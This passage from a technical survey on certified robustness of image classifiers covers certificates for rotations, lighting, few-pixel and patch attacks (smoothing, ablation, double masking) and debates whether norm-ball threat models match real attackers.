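K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its movement. The direction and distance of the flat surface are n and d. Each new pixel position is a ratio of two linear expressions in the old one. Durand and colleagues bound the resulting pixel values with an improved version of PWL, assuming that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the scene need not be flat. Earlier smoothing methods by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues can handle scenes that aren't flat, but they require a three-dimensional point cloud of each one.

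Durand and colleagues certified 25% of MNIST images and 7% of CIFAR-10 images for sideways camera turns (yaw) of 0° to 5°. On a traffic-sign benchmark, they certified no images for any of six camera motions, though 178 of those runs timed out. The effect of a given angle depends on the focal length f, because a turn of θ moves the centre of the picture by f·tan θ pixels. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images don't come from a single real camera, so the researchers chose focal lengths that gave reasonable angles.

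Their case study is closer to a real use. They tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible and was trained without a robustness objective. They certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The rotation test is harder than it sounds, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° turn would shift the centre of the picture by about 17 pixels. Some of the 99% of images not certified for rotation may still be robust to it.

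### Smoothing over the parameter

Randomized smoothing can also draw random values of θ instead of random pixel noise. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, show when this works. For brightness, each copy of the image has a random amount η added to all its pixels. If an attacker has already added b, the copies have b + η added in total. The attack has only shifted the noise, so the smoothing theorem applies in one dimension, and the answer holds for

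|b| < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.3, certifying brightness changes of up to 0.4 requires pA to be above about 0.91. The argument assumes that pixel values may exceed 1. If the system clips them, brightening an image and then darkening it no longer restores the original.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable if we measure its strength by the variance α of its kernel, since a blur of 4 followed by a blur of 5 is a blur of 9. Blur can only increase, so the smoothing noise can be exponential, which takes only positive values and certifies a larger range than normal noise. If the noise has mean m, the certified range of α runs from 0 to m·ln(1/(2(1 − pA))), which is about 39 for m = 10 and pA = 0.99.

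Rotation is not resolvable. Turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once, because the program interpolates twice. Li and colleagues handle this interpolation error by going back to pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image to N angles spread evenly over the range.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the L2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these N images.
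3. Find the ordinary smoothing radius around each of the N images.
4. Issue the certificate if every radius is larger than M. The L2 balls then cover the whole curve.

Step 2 uses a second, finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz bound, and doesn't run the network. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 angles, with 200 finer points between each neighbouring pair. Only the 556 angles need smoothing, with up to 10,000 noisy copies each. The method also blacks out everything outside the image's largest centred circle, so the corners don't matter.

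The chances of error at hundreds of angles do not add up. If the certificate is false, the true radius is too small for at least one angle, and the confidence bound would have to fail at that angle. To save time, the method checks the bound after each batch of copies and stops once it is high enough, so the bound has to allow for repeated checks.

The table lists representative results. A smoothing certificate by Li and colleagues has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, and the other certificates are deterministic.

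| Change | Images | Certified accuracy | Images tested | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° | MNIST | 98% | 100 | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 65% | 100 | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 500 | Li and colleagues |
| Rotation, ±5° | Tiny ImageNet | 18% | 100 | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 500 | Li and colleagues |
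| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 500 | Li and colleagues |
| Gaussian blur, α up to 36 | ImageNet | 51.6% | 500 | Li and colleagues |
| Brightness, ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 500 | Li and colleagues |
| Camera yaw, 0° to 5° | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 100 | Durand and colleagues |

Smoothing helps most against changes in brightness. Under the strongest brightness attack in Li and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier fell from 74.4% to 18.4%, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 70.0%. Under scaling attacks, the undefended classifier got 49.8% of the images right and the smoothed one only 36.4%. The smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 26.4% for scaling, but someone who wanted the highest accuracy under known scaling attacks would choose the undefended one.

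### Sets defined by a generative model

Snow, dusk and changes of artistic style have no known exact formula, so one can instead train a generator G, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns a changed image. The perturbation set then contains G(x, z) for every z within a chosen distance of zero.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains such a generator for lighting, using photographs of a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions each. The generator's approximation error was 0.006. Training a material-labeling network against the worst lighting in the set raised its accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 35.4%. These accuracies are not certified, though the paper also certifies some models by smoothing.

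A proof over such a set covers only images that the generator G produces, so if G never produces low sun on a wet road, the certificate doesn't cover those conditions. If G sometimes turns one class into another, the certificate requires the network to keep the original label, which is now wrong. G can also have a small error on recorded examples and a large one on other scenes. A handwritten formula can be unrealistic too (DeepCert's haze is equally thick at every distance), but a reader can see from the formula what it leaves out.

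*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) shows how one could close part of this gap in an industrial setting. The team checked a network that detects wildfires from the air. A distant fire looks like a point, which the sensor blurs over 5 × 5 pixels. Verifiers could not handle the manufacturer's function for this blur, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The claim was that the detection score stays above its threshold for every allowed combination of the four parameters that describe the fire's position, blur and intensity.

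With a limit of four hours per background image, the verifier proved the claim for 548 images, found counterexamples for 212 and timed out on 1,251. Refaeli and colleagues compared the imitation with the original function on held-out samples and found an error below the sensor's noise. They plan to verify the imitation itself. Because the original function exists, someone could in principle prove a bound on the error over the whole parameter range and then widen each pixel's range by that amount. No such proof is possible for a weather generator, because there is no exact function to compare it with.

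### Whether anyone can specify "means the same"

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity in general in a way that supports certification. Using a second network to determine whether two images mean the same thing would make the specification depend on that network's opaque workings. An attacker might fool both networks together, and a proof could be correct under the second network's measure of similarity but false about what people see. Tramèr and colleagues' theorem, that an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, supports the same conclusion.

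A certificate for rotations needs T and Θ, which can both be written down exactly, rather than a general notion of similarity. Mangal and colleagues accept this. They point out that researchers already bound the parameters of a rotation in a norm ball, and they see this as a reason to keep working on norm balls. The results above support their view, since DeepG passes its enclosure to a verifier built for pixel changes and TSS covers rotations with L2 balls.

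Their argument rules out a certificate for "every image that still shows a stop sign". A developer can only certify a list of named changes. A network may be robust to every rotation in one range and every brightness change in another but still fail on an image that is both rotated and darkened, so the combination needs its own proof. Li and colleagues certified 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10°, 70.2% when they added brightness changes of up to 10%, and 64.2% when they also allowed arbitrary pixel changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.05.

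## Certifying against patches and changes to a few pixels

A sticker on a road sign replaces some of the pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. The altered image lies outside any small L∞ or L2 ball, and no rotation, blur or lighting change produces it. Two other perturbation sets describe changes of this kind:

- The L0 set with budget k contains every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. Those pixels may be anywhere and take any values.
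- The patch set contains every image that differs from the original only inside one region of a stated size, usually a square. The region may be anywhere, and its content may be anything.

Some papers count L0 changes in pixels and others in input values. A colour pixel has three input values, so a budget of three pixels lets nine values change. The figures below are in pixels.

In a 32 × 32 image, there are 1,024 · 1,023 · 1,022 / 6 = 178,433,024 ways to choose three pixels, and each choice allows a continuous range of colours. A 5 × 5 patch covers 25 pixels but has only 28 × 28 = 784 positions in the same image. This is why certificates exist for patches of a thousand pixels, while L0 certificates usually cover only a few pixels.

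### One proof for many choices of pixels

For a linear classifier, the worst pixels to change can be found without a search. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and the four pixels with the largest effects can lower it by at most 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Changing any three pixels then lowers the margin by at most 0.9, so the prediction can't change, but changing four can lower it by 1.1, which is enough to change the prediction. A verifier can do the same calculation for a deep network after bounding the network above and below with linear functions. However, a single pair of bounds has to hold for every choice of pixels, and it is too loose to prove anything when larger numbers of pixels can change.

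A covering design divides the problem into smaller ones. It is a list of blocks of pixels such that every choice of k pixels lies inside at least one block. A simple one for k = 3 splits the 1,024 pixels into 64 groups of 16 and uses every combination of three groups as a block. Any three pixels lie in at most three groups, so some block contains them all. There are 41,664 such blocks, about 4,300 times fewer than the choices of three pixels. For each block, an ordinary verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same whatever values the block's 48 pixels take. If a proof fails, the verifier covers that block with smaller blocks and tries again. When a block is down to three pixels, an exact mixed-integer solver determines whether changing them can change the answer.

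The choice of design greatly affects the running time. The verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) compares candidate designs by predicting their block sizes, because constructing them all would take too much time and memory.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds cases that fix the positions of only some of the changed pixels. For five changed pixels in an MNIST digit, the verifier can start with 784 cases, each of which fixes the position of one changed pixel and lets the other four be anywhere. The bound for a case adds the fixed pixel's largest effect to the four largest effects among the rest. If the bound is too loose, the verifier fixes a second pixel, and so on. For each image, it first tests a sample of cases to estimate whether covering designs, fixed pixels or a mixture will be fastest.

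The table shows their results for 100 MNIST images and a small network (512 units) trained for L0 robustness. The network classified all 100 unaltered images correctly.

| Pixels changed | Certified | Certified by the best earlier tool | Counterexample known | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 52 | 30 | 43 | 5 |
| 6 | 29 | 13 | 54 | 17 |

With up to four changed pixels, the verifier determined whether the network was robust on nearly every image, and most of the images it didn't certify were vulnerable. At six pixels, checking the combinations began to take longer than the limit of 30 minutes per image. Larger images are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only ten images with up to three changed pixels, and certified four of them.

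### Hiding most of the image at random

Like smoothing with Gaussian noise, randomized ablation certifies a vote instead of the network itself. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels left visible, and return the most common answer. An attacker can influence a copy only if at least one of the changed pixels is visible in it. If the image has N pixels, of which v are visible and k have changed, the probability of that is

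Δ = 1 − C(N − k, v) / C(N, v),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a class receives more than a share 1/2 + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority whichever k pixels the attacker changes.

On MNIST, the method's median certificate was largest, at 8 pixels, when 45 of the 784 pixels were visible. Δ is then 0.38 for eight changed pixels, so a class needs about 88% of the votes. For twelve changed pixels, Δ is above 0.5, so even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels. These certificates have a small chance of being false because the vote shares are estimated from samples. They are also conservative, since the attacks that Levine and Feizi tried on MNIST had to change a median of about 31 pixels.

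### Voting over bands

A 5 × 5 patch changes 25 pixels, far more than this method can certify on MNIST. But hiding pixels at random doesn't take advantage of the patch's pixels being next to each other. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give the example of an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch. Four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block in a random position overlaps it only 25% of the time.

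Their best version keeps a vertical band of the image instead of a block. For a 32 × 32 image, bands 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, it works like this:

1. Make 32 copies of the image, one for each column. Each copy shows only the 4-pixel band that starts at that column and hides everything else. Bands that run off the right edge continue at the left.
2. Run the network on every copy. Each band votes for a class, or abstains if no class scores high enough.
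3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. Count the bands that a patch can touch. A 5-pixel patch overlaps a 4-pixel band in 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 positions, so an attacker controls at most 8 votes.
5. Compare the lead with twice that number. In the worst case, all 8 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, and the lead shrinks by 16. A lead above 16 is therefore a certificate.

If the vote is 26 to 4, with two bands abstaining, the lead is 22. The worst possible result after an attack is 18 to 12, so the answer cannot change. If the vote is 22 to 8, the lead is only 14 and the worst case is 14 to 16, so there is no certificate, although a patch that moves all eight votes may not exist. A lead of exactly 16 could end in a tie. The method gives ties to the class with the lower index, so a lead of 16 is enough only if the winner's index is lower than the rival's.

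There are only 32 bands, so the method runs the network on all of them instead of sampling at random, and the certificate holds with certainty. The certificate also covers more than the square patch it is stated for. Each band spans the full height of the image, so a strip 5 pixels wide and 32 pixels high touches the same eight bands as a 5 × 5 square. A horizontal strip 6 pixels wide and 1 pixel high isn't covered, because it touches more than eight bands.

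Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5 × 5 patch, compared with 30.3% for an earlier defence based on interval bounds. On ImageNet, a thin strip of a photograph is rarely enough to tell a thousand classes apart, and their method's accuracy was below 45% even without an attack.

### Double masking

If a mask covers the whole patch, an ordinary network can classify what remains, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this problem with two rounds of masks.

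The first step is to choose a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely inside at least one of them. For a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. Along each side, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, the minimum needed to ensure that a 32-pixel patch always fits inside a single mask.

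To classify an image, PatchCleanser does the following:

1. Run the network on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose answer differs from the most common one and add every mask to it in turn as a second mask. If all of these two-mask copies give the same answer as the one-mask copy, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes step 2, return the most common answer from step 1.

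To certify a clean image with a known label, PatchCleanser runs the network on the image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If every prediction is correct, PatchCleanser returns the right class for any patch in the set. With 36 masks, the test takes 666 runs of the network.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask M covers it. Every copy that includes M is then identical to the same copy of the clean image, so the network classifies it correctly. None of the three steps can now return a wrong class:

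- Step 1 would need all 36 copies to agree on the wrong class, but the copy with M gives the right one.
- In step 2, a wrong answer would have to survive every second mask. One of those masks is M, which brings back the right answer and breaks the agreement.
- Step 3 could return a wrong class only if the most common answer were wrong. But the copy with M would then be in the minority, all of its two-mask copies would be correct, and step 2 would already have returned the right answer.

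The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it applies to any image classifier. But certifying an image requires the classifier to recognise partly hidden objects. Small objects are hard to certify because two masks can together cover the whole object, leaving only the background to classify.

The test also has to start from a clean image. A live system has no label, so it would have to check whether the network gives every masked copy the same answer as the unmasked input. If a patch has changed that answer, the copy with M gets a different one and the test fails. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacked version of a certified image can therefore never be certified this way, even though PatchCleanser still classifies it correctly. Its method uses up to four masks at once and can certify both clean and attacked images. With 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, it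 certified 24.8% of 500 attacked images and 39.5% of clean images. Double masking certified 53.4% of clean images in the same tests.

### Results on ImageNet

Most papers report results for one 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of the pixels. The table gives accuracies and speeds from *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), all measured on the same graphics card. PatchGuard, an earlier defence, computes each feature from a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features.

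| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| Levine and Feizi's vote | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |

PatchCleanser more than doubled the best earlier certified accuracy and lost only about one point of clean accuracy. (The original paper gives slightly higher figures, 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, for a network pretrained on more images.) PatchCleanser is slow, and PatchCURE saves computation by running the first part of the network once, on the whole image, and applying the masks to the features inside the network. Applying the masks later repeats less computation. The fastest version repeats almost none, but each of its features depends on only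 part of the image, which lowers both clean and certified accuracy.

Better training has since raised the figure a little. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) quotes 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for the strongest earlier method in its comparison. It reports 75.5% and 84.5% for its own method, which needs only one round of masks, but its theorems don't establish that the method's answers are certified. They show that at least k masks cover any patch. When the masked copies disagree, the method returns a class that receives exactly k votes. Suppose k is 6 and the six copies whose masks cover the patch answer "dog". The patch might lead another six copies to answer "fox" and the rest "cat". "Dog" and "fox" would then both have exactly six votes, and the rule doesn't determine which one wins. Until a proof covers the vote as well, 64.9% is the safer figure to use.

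One round of masks is enough for a weaker guarantee called certified detection. The system must warn whenever a patch has made the network's answer wrong, but it doesn't have to find the right answer. Suppose the network classifies every one-mask copy of the clean image correctly. If a patch then makes its answer wrong, that answer will differ from the one it gives for the copy whose mask covers the patch, and the system can warn whenever answers differ. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, this kind of defence certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. However, an attacker can set off the warning at will, which is a serious problem in a vehicle with no driver to take over.

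*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images with some wrongly classified masked copies, as long as the network has low confidence in those wrong answers. This reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet from 9.1 points, for the best earlier method, to 0.1. The system also warns when the network has low confidence in its answer for a masked copy, so some clean images will trigger warnings too. Readers should check whether a certified accuracy for patches refers to right answers or to warnings, because warnings are much easier to guarantee.

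### Object detectors

An object detector has to find objects as well as name them, and a patch can make it miss one. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first provable protection against such hiding attacks by adapting robust image classifiers. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead masks parts of the image and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. The masks can remove a patch even if the defender doesn't know its shape, size or position. A separate procedure then checks, for each object, whether the system would still find it under every attack in the threat model.

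According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker certified 10 to 40 percentage points more than earlier methods, while clean performance fell by about 1%. These certificates concern missed objects and don't rule out a patch that makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels. This is useful for scenes with more than one object, but it doesn't locate the objects.

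### How well a patch describes a physical attack

The patch set is a better model of a physical attack than a small L∞ or L2 ball. An attacker generally needs access to the network's input values to add a faint pattern to every pixel, but can add a patch by printing it and sticking it on an object. The patch set allows for the fact that a sticker is local, can be easy to see, and can have any design. It also includes patterns that no printer could reproduce, so the certificate holds regardless of print quality.

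Patch defences without proofs have failed too. Levine and Feizi describe one for 42 × 42 patches on ImageNet that was the best available until a new attack cut its accuracy to 14%.

The main difficulty is that a certificate limits the patch size to a share of the image, while a sticker has a fixed size in centimetres. Halving the camera's distance from the sticker doubles the sticker's width and height in the image, so its area quadruples. A sticker that fills 2% of the frame at 20 metres fills 32% at 5 metres. The table combines this scaling with the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNet for larger square patches.

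| Distance | Share of the image | Side of the square | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2% | 32 pixels | 62.1% |
| 10 m | 8% | 64 pixels | 46.1% |
| 5.7 m | 25% | 112 pixels | 20.5% |
| 5 m | 32% | 128 pixels | Below 20.5% |

For every row, the defender must choose masks for that patch size in advance. If the real patch is larger than the masks allow, the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer, and clean accuracy stayed above 80% even with masks for a 112-pixel patch, but fewer images then receive a certificate. A system that crops each sign and enlarges it to a standard size mostly avoids the problem, because the sticker's share of the crop hardly changes with distance. The certificate then covers only the crop, and the patch could still disrupt the program that finds the sign.

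Attackers may also use more than one sticker, or a sticker that isn't square. A certificate for a square covers any shape that fits inside it, but a long strip of tape may not fit even if its area is smaller. Xiang and colleagues tested both cases on 500 ImageNet images:

| Attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| Any rectangle, up to 1% of the image | 49.8% |
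| One square, 2% of the image | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% of the image each | 45.8% |

The rectangle result covers thousands of patch shapes with masks of only six shapes, chosen so that every rectangle of the allowed area fits inside one of them. Two patches are harder to certify against because the defender has to try every pair of masks in each round. With 36 masks, the certificate would require a correct answer on 66,711 different copies of the image, compared with 666 for one patch. The difficulty also grows quickly with patch size. Zhou and colleagues found that neither of the two earlier defences they tested could certify any 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

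Disturbances that no attacker caused can break the same assumptions. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) gives the example of medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once.

Certification results on road signs, the usual example of a target, depend heavily on training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two networks for German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images, because the networks had never seen masked signs and misclassified them. After training with masks, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The tests used only digital patches, so they didn't check whether a printed sticker stays within the certified region when photographed.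 Blur and image compression can spread a sticker's effect slightly beyond its edges, so it would be sensible to certify a patch somewhat larger than the sticker.

Some physical attacks fall outside the patch set. A projector can change every pixel of a sign, and a printed cover can replace its whole surface. To include such attacks, the patch would have to be as large as the sign. Double masking would then hide the sign completely, and the network would have to classify the sign from the road behind it. A brightness certificate may apply if the light changes evenly across the image, but it does not cover a projected pattern.

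## Whether the certified changes match real attacks and real faults

A projector or a printed cover can fool a system that has a patch certificate without contradicting the proof. Every perturbation set has gaps like this, because an attacker who wants a result, such as a missed stop sign, will choose the easiest way to get it. Norm balls have drawn the most criticism for these gaps.

### Attackers with other options

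Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences shared one set of rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They then looked for real attackers who face such rules, and sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
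|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match illegally, with the picture cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A banned person walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Any input that delivers a certain content | Spam and malware |
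| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A norm ball is closest to the first row, the only one without a convincing example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer, but they can make an obvious change if a subtle one fails. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Both take far less skill than computing a faint pattern, and knocking the sign down works against every network.

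Whether a certificate applies to a real attack depends on the starting input as much as on the size of the change. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original message to serve as the centre of a certified ball. An attacker who can choose the input may not need to change anything, because some ordinary inputs are already misclassified. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that defences which lower clean accuracy make it easier. The CIFAR-10 network with the best certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255 misclassifies 42.8% of unaltered test images, so someone submitting random test images would need between two and three attempts on average to find an error.

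Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a somewhat different view in the paper, arguing that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to the conditions they expect. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defended network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same calculation works for certified networks. Suppose an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 95% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, and that a share p of inputs is attacked within an L∞ radius of 2/255. The certified network for that radius has 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, so the two do equally well when

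0.95(1 − p) = 0.835(1 − p) + 0.66p,

which gives p ≈ 15%. For the 8/255 network, p is about 52%. These are upper limits, because accuracy under attack may exceed certified accuracy, and they treat all mistakes as equally costly. Still, few systems receive more attacked inputs than ordinary ones.

A norm ball also includes changes that many attackers can't make, because it lets them set every input value independently. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign, for example, can't alter the sky behind it. Mangal and colleagues, who defend norm balls, acknowledge that critics say the ball both restricts attackers in ways that reality doesn't and gives them control over the input that they rarely have.

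### Distance and what people notice

A ball could still describe an attacker who has to avoid being noticed, if distance matched how different two pictures look to people. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested this by asking 399 people to label 25 small pictures each. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

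| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of the pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6.0 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The study shows that two changes of equal size can have very different effects on people. It doesn't show that customary radii are too large, because the L2 distance it used is six times the largest customary radius and the L∞ distance is about three times.

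An image can also look much like the original and still be numerically far from it. Sharif and colleagues measured two such CIFAR-10 images, which had been slightly rotated and shifted, and found L2 distances of at least 15.8 and L∞ distances of at least 0.87 from the originals. An attacker who only needs to avoid attention can therefore make changes far outside any ball that a verifier could usefully certify.

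### How attackers of deployed systems work

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers examined a small subset of the rest. Those pages used evasion tricks known for decades.

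This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. A page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the cases it was uncertain about, and an incident database contains only what people notice and report. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later sources mostly agree. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse analysed 32 AI security incidents, many of which stemmed from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. However, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022),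 a survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of evasion in practice. AI agents that write attack code on request may also have made gradient attacks easier since most of this evidence was collected.

Attacks may also assume more access than outsiders have. About 55% of the computer vision attacks catalogued for *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, assume full knowledge of the model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. These survey figures measure exposure, so they don't show how many systems were attacked.

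The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. Among the practitioners, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries, about as many allowed an unlimited number, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many published attacks need. Skilled attackers can succeed with fewer queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and according to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

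A certificate rules out every counterexample in the ball, including any that someone could find by guessing, so whether attackers compute gradients matters less for a certificate than for other defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The kind of input that attackers submit matters more to an assessor than how they produced it. For example, a phishing page that resembles nothing in the training data isn't a small change to a tested page.

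### The ball as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues' main argument for norm balls applies even if attackers go outside them. If a faint, meaningless pattern changes a network's answer, the network must be relying on something that has no bearing on the right answer. They compare this to a model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear with dogs, so the model may do well on a test set, but nobody should trust it on new pictures. On this view, a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones, so robustness in a small norm ball is a minimum requirement.

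They add that larger models and more data have not removed the problem. Robustness may also help the larger system that uses the network. In the studies they cite, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were locally robust, and more accurate vision allowed stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole system.

The ball is also precisely defined, unlike a general notion of similarity, so a claim about it can be proved. The proof holds against every attack that stays within the ball, including attacks no one has invented yet. Proof matters because defences without it have a poor record. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 such defences that three later papers found to be weaker than first reported.

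The argument from precision is sound, but it applies only inside the ball. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs just one undefended route, and that a certificate is unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The cycle of attack and defence can continue through changes like these.

The argument that robustness in the ball is a minimum requirement is strong when an attacker can make every change in the ball, and possibly others, because a network that withstands such an attacker must be robust in the ball. The argument fails if the attacker can't make all of those changes. PatchCleanser, for example, can certify an ordinary classifier's answers against patches, and its proof doesn't require robustness to faint changes across the whole image.

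Passing the test also does not show that a network uses sensible features. The certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested still disagreed with people about most of the hand-edited digits, so failing at a small radius is more informative than passing.

### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

The mismatch with real threats would matter much less if robustness in a ball made networks robust in general. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which robustness in a ball improved robustness to other kinds of change, and others that link it to better performance on unfamiliar data. But Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the best solutions for norm balls did not seem to generalise to other threats.

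Gilmer and colleagues' own test used Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had tried hard to break it within that limit and had not succeeded. The new attacks ignored the limit but left the digit readable:

- The first changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.
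- The second drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

Training or certifying at a larger radius would not solve this. The altered images are so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to include them would also include digits of other classes. MNIST is an extreme case, though, because its backgrounds are almost uniformly black and the network was never trained on a bright one. A network trained on varied photographs might classify the altered images more accurately.

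A certificate in one norm often implies only a weak certificate in another, and any robustness beyond that depends on the network. Gilmer and colleagues cite a finding that the same MNIST network was vulnerable to small changes in other norms. Separate MNIST networks had achieved strong robustness in each of the usual norms, but no single network had achieved it in all of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to pixel changes helps with rotations and shifts. Sharif and colleagues cite a study in which the best defences for norm balls failed against rotations and shifts. But Balunović and colleagues certified more shifted digits when they added adversarial pixel noise to training on such digits, though perhaps mainly because the noise made the proof easier. Robustness to pixel changes seems to be a useful addition to training on the change of interest, but a poor replacement for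 it.

Some attacks have no clear perturbation set to test. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as examples that are hard to specify mathematically. It argues that no single, simple type of change is likely to capture what a deployed model will encounter. An assessor who wants to know how a certified network handles fog or eyeglasses has to test it on them, and should report the result as a test.

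### Random faults and worst-case attacks

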